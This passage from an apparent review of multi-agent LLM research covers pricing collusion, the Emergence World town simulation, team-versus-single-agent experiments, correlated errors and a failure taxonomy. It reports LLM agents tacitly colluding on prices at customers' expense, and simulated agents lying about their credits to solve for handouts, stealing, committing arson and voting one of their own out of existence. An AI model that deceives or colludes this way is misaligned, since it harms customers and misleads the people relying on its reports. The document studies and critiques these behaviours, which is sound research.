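In the games so far, agents that cooperate mostly help one another, but when agents set prices for rival sellers, their cooperation comes at the customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents were not told to collude and could not message each other, but each could see past prices and leave itself notes for its next turn.

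The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, which the researchers could calculate. In a separate test with a single seller, the model found a profitable price, so the high prices were unlikely to be just mistakes. The agents' reasoning also suggested that they were avoiding price wars, and the collusion condition in the previous section depends on the threat of such wars.

Small changes to apparently harmless phrases in the instructions changed how high prices went. A seller could therefore unintentionally deploy an agent that colludes, and a regulator would not detect this by searching the instructions for the word "collude". However, the simulated market resembles those in economics textbooks, from which a model may have learned that price wars are bad for profits. Real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers, which could make high prices harder to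 sustain.

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and buy something. Because the researchers decided what each customer wanted and what each business offered, they could compare every purchase with the best one available.

In a market of synthetic customers and businesses, leading models came close to the best overall result, but only when the search reliably found suitable businesses. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Developers might reduce this problem by making an agent collect several offers before it chooses.

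## Simulated worlds that run for days or weeks

The games and markets in the previous section gave agents narrow choices, such as how much to fish or what price to charge. A few projects instead give agents a whole town, many possible actions and no set task. An early example is Project Sid, which the company Altera AI ran in Minecraft in 2024 for four hours, or 12 days of game time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Sid's agents took up specialised jobs, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including religion. All of the agents ran on models from one company, so the project could not show how much the results depended on the model.

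Emergence World, a platform from the start-up Emergence AI, ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days and varied the model between towns. Four towns each used one model for all their agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten characters, including Flora, who managed resources, and Kade, who took risks.

### How the town works

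Each agent has three memories: a dated record of events, a diary in which it summarises its experiences, and a list of its relationships. It can act only through tools, and there are more than 120 of them. About 30 are always available, and about 40 appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 more depend on circumstances. For example, an agent must be in the library to do research and in the town hall to vote. The town's weather matches New York's, and agents can read the news and search the internet.

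An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their achievements at regular meetings, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. Town hall proposals need 70 per cent approval. A separate language-model agent, the administrator, carries out approved proposals, which can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent.

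The agents' instructions partly encourage behaviour that the study counts as crime. Every agent has a need for influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to meet it, with a warning that physical violence is criminal. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", is assigned to manufacture conflict, and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to "take what you can". Akkil and colleagues included the tools for committing crimes to create moral dilemmas. The crime figures therefore show how each model handles conflicting instructions, and the models may behave differently when their prompts don't suggest violence.

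The towns differ slightly in their prompts as well as in their models, because each prompt names the model that powers the agent. An agent may therefore act partly on what its training data contains about Claude or Grok. Researchers could test this by running the same model under another model's name.

### Five different outcomes

The survival and voting results below come from the paper, and the crime totals from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

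| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes at the town hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55 to 85 per cent in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, with approval near 55 per cent |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals, with high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | Proposals, but no votes |

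The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to the constitution by the end. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. The prompt told agents not to vote for everything, but ten copies of one model will tend to support the same proposals, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence that the proposals were good.

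The Grok and Gemini towns each had almost the same number of crimes, about 46 a day. Rule-breaking made up 5.3 per cent of the Gemini agents' actions and 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents'. Yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died. Agents in this world die only when their energy runs out or the town votes to remove them, so punches don't kill. Thefts may have left some Grok agents unable to pay for energy, but the amount of crime alone cannot explain why their town collapsed.

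The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but this is weak evidence of restraint. The paper gives that town a violation rate of 0.4 per cent. If that rate counts the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions in total before they died, compared with 1,826 by Kade alone in the Claude town.

### Deception in the town without crime

The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most verified deception. Akkil and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify all 70,489 actions from the five towns, then checked each possible deception against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town. In a typical case, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, although the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. They set aside 11 other flagged cases, in which agents spread false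 claims as part of declared experiments.

Elsewhere the classifier flagged far more deception than the records could support.

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

One of the classifier's errors was to flag as a lie a complaint that another agent had stolen credits and set a building on fire. The logs showed that the complaint was true. A study that relied on the classifier alone would have counted some victims' reports as lies.

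The ranking of the towns is less reliable than the individual cases. An agent that repeats one false claim to five others adds five to the count, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town had 18 cases in 15 days and the Grok town had four in about four days, so both had roughly one a day. The check also detects lies more easily when there is a record to compare them with. A false bank balance is easy to expose, but half the flags in the Gemini town concerned stories with no such record.

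The timing of the deception supports long runs better than the total does. The classifier raised no flags in the Claude town for the first nine days, two on the tenth and the rest over the following week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that how a town will end up is clear within the first week, which would give operators time to intervene. That may hold for violence, but a one-week test would have given the Claude town a clean record on deception as well as violence.

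### Does conduct depend on the neighbours?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. They call this normative drift and conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of agents and their environment. They base this on comparing the mixed town with the four single-model towns. If they are right, a developer who tests a model alone may learn little about how it will behave among other companies' agents.

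| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations per 100 actions, single-model town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 2 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three. Flora broke a rule in 7.8 per cent of actions and Anchor in 0.6 per cent, although they shared a model and a town. Role, circumstances or luck can therefore have a larger effect than most of those attributed to neighbours in the comparison.

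Grok's drop from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent compares different sets of characters, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence. Grok powered all ten characters in its own town but only three in the mixed one: a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and the intelligence specialist. Flora and Anchor, who took part in the first fights in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns.

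The neighbours may still have caused some of the drop. When Blackbox punched Anchor in the Grok town, Anchor punched back within the same minute. With fewer neighbours who retaliate like this, Grok agents would get into fewer fights even if their own tendencies stayed the same. That would support the broader claim that safety depends on the population, even if no agent adopted new norms.

There is much less evidence about Claude. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three on the tenth day, threatening Flora once and stealing from Flora twice. By then, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice.

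In the Claude town, the same character had committed none in 1,826 actions. At the mixed town's rate of three in 4,122, we would expect

$$1{,}826 \times \frac{3}{4{,}122} \approx 1.3$$

violations, and even if violations occurred independently, a run of that length would have none about one time in four. The other nine Claude agents also had clean records, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger. But Kade's three acts belonged to one quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

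Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so a model with a fixed tendency to retaliate would have behaved peacefully there and stolen from Flora in the mixed town, even if it learned nothing from its neighbours. On deception, the Claude agents even behaved better among the worse-behaved neighbours of the mixed town. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions there came from a Claude agent, though there were only two Claude agents in that town.

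The paper's other evidence for drift is that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to Emergence AI's announcement, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left only three to commit crimes or be victims of them.

A direct test would run the same character many times with different neighbours. Researchers could run Kade on Claude with nine Claude agents in one set of towns and nine Gemini agents in another, then repeat both sets with the arson tool disabled. Retaliation would be the better explanation if Kade stole only in towns where somebody had burned down its home, but the case for learned norms would be stronger if it also stole from agents who had done it no harm.

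### Two crime totals and many headlines

The announcement lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, compared with 237 in the paper. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, repeats the higher figure. According to the paper, its crime measure covers only successful punches, thefts and arson, so the announcement may also have counted threats or failed attempts. But the paper's 237 crimes already include Kade's threat, so a stricter definition cannot fully explain the difference. The two documents may also describe different runs, since the company ran each town several times.

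The paper also gives two figures for the number of fires Flora started, 28 in one place and 56 in another. Some conclusions would barely change with the higher figure. For example, Flora and Mira's share of violations would rise only from 91 to 92 per cent. But a violation rate for Flora could be substantially wrong, and so could any comparison that relies on the mixed town's total.

Press coverage mostly followed the announcement. Euronews (2026) reported the company's crime figures for the single-model towns and said Claude had the strongest outcome. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest and quoted the company but no independent researcher. The announcement did not include the deception audit, so journalists who relied on the announcement could not have known about the 18 cases.

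Some accounts claimed more than the evidence supported. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* mentioned Grok's "crime spree" in its headline, although Gemini's town had just as much crime per day and lasted much longer. The Chinese article reported that Claude agents had learned to steal and threaten to survive. The announcement had offered a similar explanation, but the logs show one agent retaliating against an arsonist.

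According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September, the researchers think agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. Time cannot be the main reason in the Grok town, where the fighting began within hours.

*AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the simulated fires and thefts as realised harm to "virtual communities and property". Anyone counting incidents from such a database should separate cases like this from those in which agents damaged real systems.

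### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

Emergence World states some rules only in text and enforces others in code. The prompt and the tool's description both ban theft, but agents can still steal. The code requires agents to vote in the town hall and blocks any attempt to vote from home, whatever reason the agent gives. All 683 crimes in the Gemini town broke rules that were stated only in text.

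Akkil and colleagues therefore recommend putting important limits in code. They cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of producing a certain behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out. The experiment by Akkil and colleagues did not test the recommendation, because no town blocked theft or arson in code. Still, an agent can't use a tool that the program refuses to run. A company that deploys agents could leave out the arson tool, but researchers testing whether agents will commit arson have to include it.

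Code is much less effective against lies. In the mixed town, an agent named Genome tried to send another agent one credit, but the program blocked the transfer because Genome could not afford it. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The ledger protected the money, as a grounded variable would in Concordia, but it could not stop Genome from making a false claim. One remedy is to let recipients check the ledger themselves, though the prompt already showed agents roughly how many credits every other agent had, and this evidently did not stop the false appeals for help.

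The administrator caused a different kind of error. Agents in the mixed town voted to create a new resident named Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome. Akkil and colleagues later counted an agent's reference to Lux as confirmed misinformation because no such agent existed. The agent may have relied on the town's official record, which was wrong. Checking a statement against the database can show that it is false, but not that the agent intended to deceive.

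### What a single run can establish

Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and do not claim to rank the models. They used cheaper versions instead of each company's best model because running ten agents with so many tools for 15 days is expensive. According to its technical name, the Grok version was also a non-reasoning model. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that counts of crimes and votes are imperfect proxies for order and self-government.

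One run is enough to show that something can happen. We now know that a Claude agent can steal from an arsonist, that agents with no recorded violence can make false appeals for money, and that a group can die out with almost no crime. A developer can add these cases to a list of things to test before deployment.

Estimating how often an outcome occurs takes many runs. The ten agents in a town influence one another constantly, so a town is closer to one observation than to ten. Akkil and colleagues say that each town turned out broadly the same way whenever they repeated it, which is reassuring, but a few matching runs would still leave the frequency uncertain. For example, if the Grok town's true chance of collapse were only 37 per cent, three runs would all end in collapse about one time in 20.

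Causes are even harder to establish, because a long run contains thousands of events that could each have mattered. The announcement presents Mira's deletion as a milestone. After relations in the mixed town had broken down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The diary entry cannot show why Mira voted that way, because it is more output from the same model. As in Rehm's ballots on removal, a small difference in the prompt might have reversed the vote.

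Stronger models may behave differently. According to an unofficial copy of the project page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a second season will use Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2, again with a mixed town. If the new Grok town is peaceful, the cause could be the newer model or the added reasoning. The company would need to run the same version with reasoning switched off to find out which.

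## Experiments comparing teams of agents with a single agent

In experiments so far, whether a team of agents does better than a single agent has depended mostly on the task and on how much computation the single agent is allowed to use.

### Five designs on six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using the same prompts and tools throughout. The strongest of the nine models they tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

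In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program joins the outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate for several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
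| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web search | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on web search (35 per cent) and office work (66 per cent).

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. A single agent worked through these sources one after another and covered too little. Crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft doesn't split like this. The single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite on the grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only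 the third agent was needed, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues use a regression on all 260 results to derive a practical rule that adding agents stops improving results once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of the tasks. A strong single agent plausibly leaves a team less room to improve, but the 45 per cent figure is unreliable because it is the ratio of two estimates, and one of them, the effect of adding agents, was not significantly different from zero.

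The six tasks don't fully fit the rule either. Single agents scored above the threshold on office work, where decentralised teams did slightly better, and below it on command-line tasks, where centralised teams did worse. Whether the work can be split into parts seems to predict the results better, although only financial analysis showed a large gain.

### How far errors multiply

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. They don't compare numbers of wrong answers, because a single agent already fails on more than half of its tasks and a team can't fail 17 times as often.

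The ratio of failure rates measures the effect on results. Independent teams completed 37.0 per cent of tasks on average and single agents 46.6 per cent, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} = 1.18$$

Centralised teams completed 46.3 per cent, and their ratio is 1.01. An orchestrator seems to avoid the losses of the independent design, but on average it doesn't improve on a single agent.

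The independent team is also a poor test of independent work. Its program joined the outputs without a vote, so a correct majority could not override a mistake. Its results are therefore not evidence against majority voting.

Kim and colleagues matched the designs on reasoning tokens but not on total tokens. Centralised teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

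### Why unequal budgets flattered teams

Earlier studies often gave the team an even larger advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that researchers often compare a team with a single attempt by one agent. Five agents that debate for two rounds call the model ten times, so a better score may come from the extra attempts rather than the debate.

The paper calculates how many separate attempts would cost as much as a debate. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, the number is

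$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where *r* is the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes and does not merely read. For five agents, two rounds and an *r* of one half, this gives 10 + 20 × 0.5, or 20 attempts. A fair opponent for that debate would be a vote among 20 answers.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, whether debate improved accuracy depended on what it was compared with. Across 14 pairings of a model with a set of questions, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. But a simple vote among the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate used more computation and lowered the accuracy.

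Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent and the study also reported results for repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the team no longer led when the single agent had repeated attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given several attempts or a matched budget. This average covers very different tasks and ways of matching budgets, so it does not predict how any particular team would perform.

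In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents, giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons. Answering the questions required linking several facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for four models on two sets of questions.

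| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence for teams. Tran and Kiela found that no design could reason usefully with so few tokens and that Google's interface did not control the budget exactly. About half of the sequential team's lead came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions. At 10,000 tokens, debate did almost as well as the single agent, but the single agent typically used far fewer of its available tokens.

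Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. An agent writes its message from its context, so the message can't carry more information about the answer than the context does. An ideal reader with the whole context would therefore do at least as well as one that receives only messages. Language models are not ideal readers, though, so a team may help when a single agent has trouble using its context.

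To test this, the researchers damaged the context given to one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to the clutter in an ordinary set of documents, did not put the team ahead.

### A team that serves customers

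A team has less opportunity to split the work in customer service, because only one agent can talk to the customer at a time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a three-agent team with a single agent on airline, retail and telecom cases. In the team, an orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The single agent did all three jobs.

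Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six small and medium-sized models. They capped the total tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and industry that passed their checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 pairings in their main analysis, the team's completion rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (confidence interval 12 to 44).

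The 45 per cent rule predicted that the team would win two of the pairings, but the team lost them by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those pairings, and to do so it spent 5.5 times the single agent's median.

The team was seriously handicapped, though, because its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not repeat the full experiment with it. In the pairing that ended in a tie, using a different language model to simulate the customer also gave the team a ten-point lead. The study is good evidence against this team, but it can't show how a better-built one would perform.

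### Five ways to organise forecasters

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied only how the agents worked together. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools. They forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. The events were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web.

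The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score also has a breakdown:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for this set. Calibration error is high if, for example, events forecast at 80 per cent happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if events with different forecasts happen at different rates.

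| Organisation | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline: a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster in turn | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Average of three independent agents | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

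The betting market's prices scored 0.152. The pipeline nearly matched this score, but its agents could look up past prices and may have mostly followed them.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recorded a prediction for each of the five designs and count three predictions as successful. They expected the orchestrator to produce well-calibrated forecasts, but its calibration error was the second highest. They correctly expected the discussion that continued until agents agreed to have the lowest discrimination.

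The most useful comparison is between that discussion and the average of independent agents, because both used about 15,000 tokens per question. Forcing the agents to agree gave a worse score, but none of the ten pairs of designs differed significantly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the gaps involving forced agreement would take about 500 questions. The study did not test a single agent working alone, so it can help a developer choose between team designs but not decide whether to use a team at all.

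### How often models make the same mistake

Averaging or voting helps only if the agents' errors partly cancel out. If two models each pick a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models actually agree when both are wrong, using large sets of test results, one covering 349 models, and found substantial agreement.

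Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87 per cent of the time, and both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions. These are extreme cases, but they show that using models from two companies does not guarantee independent answers.

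More accurate models also tended to agree with each other more often when wrong, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. A team of strong models may therefore gain less from voting than their separate scores suggest. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern. Some of a strong model's few recorded errors could be on questions where the model is right and the key is wrong, and two strong models would then agree on an answer marked wrong.

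The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 per cent of the models would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled each model's answers to difficult science questions five times. Among pairs of answers from two models where at least one was wrong, it measured the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For four example pairs of models, this share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. These shares are lower than the agreement rates above because the total includes cases where only one model was wrong. Because the range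 is wide, a developer could find a much more independent reviewer by testing several candidates on the same cases.

A different model can still be a bad choice if it is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' web-search experiments, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

### When agents give way to a majority

Discussion can also spread a mistake to agents that did not make it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested people in groups whose other members all gave the same obviously wrong answer in certain trials. The people being tested went along with it in about 32 per cent of those trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the test by showing a model the same wrong answer from seven other participants before it answers.

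*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one agent among six others and varied how many of them shared an opinion. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B's conformity rate was 69.9 per cent when all six agreed and 32.6 per cent when three did.

Conformity can be reasonable. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, but an agent with a difficult question has good reason to take six other agents' answers seriously. If all six run on the same model and share its mistakes, however, an agent that treats their answers as independent will give up a correct answer too easily.

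*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents yielding to a majority still represent the premise behind their original answer. Agreement at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence that any agent was persuaded. A developer can preserve a record of the initial disagreement by saving each agent's answer before the discussion begins.

It is less clear how often debates suppress correct minorities. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment in which weak models corrected only 3.6 per cent of biased stances during debates, and interprets this as agents abandoning correct judgements for the majority's. But a low correction rate could just as well mean that agents with wrong answers stuck to them.

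The two kinds of change need separate counts. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round of debate, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if these chances are constant, a round raises the agents' average accuracy *p* only when

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. Agents that start at 50 per cent accuracy rise to 55 per cent after a round, but those that start at 80 per cent fall to 76. At 90 per cent, debate helps only if wrong agents are more than nine times as likely to change their answers as right ones. A debate that helps weaker models could therefore make stronger ones less accurate, even if they rarely abandon right answers. In practice, *a* and *b* also depend on how many agents disagree, as the test with Llama3-70B showed, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

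### When each agent holds a different fact

If all agents receive the same text, messages between them can't add information about the answer, but they can if each agent knows something different. Psychologists have studied this second situation in people since the 1980s and call it a hidden profile.

Suppose three agents are choosing between two flats. All three know the same two advantages of flat B, and each knows a different advantage of flat A, so they would all vote for B. If they shared what they knew, they would choose A, which has three advantages to B's two. Adding more agents with the same kind of partial view would not change the result of the vote.

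*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks of this kind to compare a group's answer after discussion with that of a single agent that has all the facts. Since the single agent can solve the tasks, a group's failure must come from how its members share and combine information.

*Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of agents repeat many of the failures seen in people, and cites HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each member has only part of the information. On such tasks, human groups spend more of their discussion on facts everyone already knows, and they are significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have the full information.

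In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents that each held part of the evidence had to choose among four options. After a debate, they scored below chance and below agents in a control condition whose messages had the wrong content. Scores can fall below chance in this kind of task, called a hidden profile, because the facts that all the agents share point to a wrong option. The experiment used only one open-weight model, and agents using a stronger model might be better at asking each other for evidence.

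For the flats, the simplest remedy is a program that collects all five facts and gives them to one agent. This works if the facts fit in one context window and their owners are willing to share them.

### What can be said for teams

The results for financial analysis support using a team when the work splits into largely independent parts. Teams may also finish sooner, which success rates do not measure, and a company that needs an answer within the hour may be willing to pay for three agents. Using a team does not save tokens, however. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of app development, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

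Separate contexts are useful when one agent can't handle everything, for example because the material is too long or too corrupted, or because two companies won't show each other their files. Tran and Kiela's experiment supports using them for corrupted material, but only with heavy corruption and one model. Agents with separate contexts also have to pass on the facts that matter, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that developers should not rely on conversation for this. Requiring each agent to hand over a list of its findings would be safer.

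The evidence on independent checking is mixed. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, single agents left out necessary information in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent. Yet the centralised teams did not complete more tasks overall, so their overhead must have roughly cancelled out the benefit of checking. Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in wrongful changes to the database, but their database agent had no power to refuse an order. They designed a version with a checker that could block orders but did not test it.

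They also cite a more encouraging result by Kang and colleagues, whose checker compared an agent's actions with the conversation. It added 6 to 12 percentage points to the share of airline cases that the agent completed in all four attempts. The study did not match costs, so spending the same money another way might have produced a similar gain. Still, this kind of checker can judge actions against evidence instead of relying only on another agent's opinion.

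There is much less evidence on the strongest models of 2026. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to plan eight electricity systems, once with a single agent and once with a team. The team's plans cost the same as the single agent's for five systems and slightly more for the other three. Much of this task is numerical optimisation, so the way the agents are organised has less effect on the result.

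If stronger models pass more tasks alone, teams should help less on the tasks researchers have used so far. It is harder to say whether teams would help with work that takes days and produces more material than one context window can hold. A fair test would give a team and a single agent the same model and the same total budget, let the single agent keep notes and make several attempts, and record the time taken as well as the result.

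## What the records of failed runs show

Researchers read traces, the full records of messages and actions from each run, to find where a run went wrong, which a success rate doesn't show. In the March revenue example, the trace would show that the planner misread the file in its first message and that no agent later checked the plan against the file.

### How researchers turn traces into counts

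Researchers usually begin by reading some of the runs and drafting a list of failure types. Several people then label the same runs separately and compare their labels. If they disagree too often, they rewrite the definitions and try again. Once they agree well enough, they have a language model label the rest, because reading thousands of long traces themselves would take too much time.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

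$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labellers check 100 runs for a rare failure and each reports it in 10. By chance they would agree on about 82 runs, mostly ones where neither reported the failure. If they actually agree on 96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.78. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

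A high kappa means that people apply the definitions in the same way, which they may have learned to do by talking to each other. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* by Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), two people sorted code repositories by whether they contained agent software. Their kappa rose from 0.32 in the first round to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. Such agreement makes the counts repeatable, but both people could still be wrong.

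### The 2025 taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the taxonomy that most later work builds on. MAST was developed from a close analysis of 150 traces and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Some of the rarer types may have come up once or not at all in so few traces, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on those. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen.

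| Group | Typical failure | Share of recorded failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | The instructions are ambiguous, or the roles are badly defined | 42 per cent |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent acts without taking account of what another knows or intends | 37 per cent |
| Task verification | The team stops too early or checks its result badly | 21 per cent |

These shares come from an analysis of just over 200 traces, as reported in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and they shifted by a few percentage points as the dataset grew. They add up to 100% because they are percentages of all failures, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures.

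*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) describes one of the annotated failures. A coder agent in MetaGPT had to schedule a daily job, but it put a clock time, in hours and minutes, in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester agent then tested the schedule without checking the format. The dataset classifies this as misalignment between agents because the tester did not account for the coder's false belief about the format. It could just as well count as poor verification or a simple coding error by the model.

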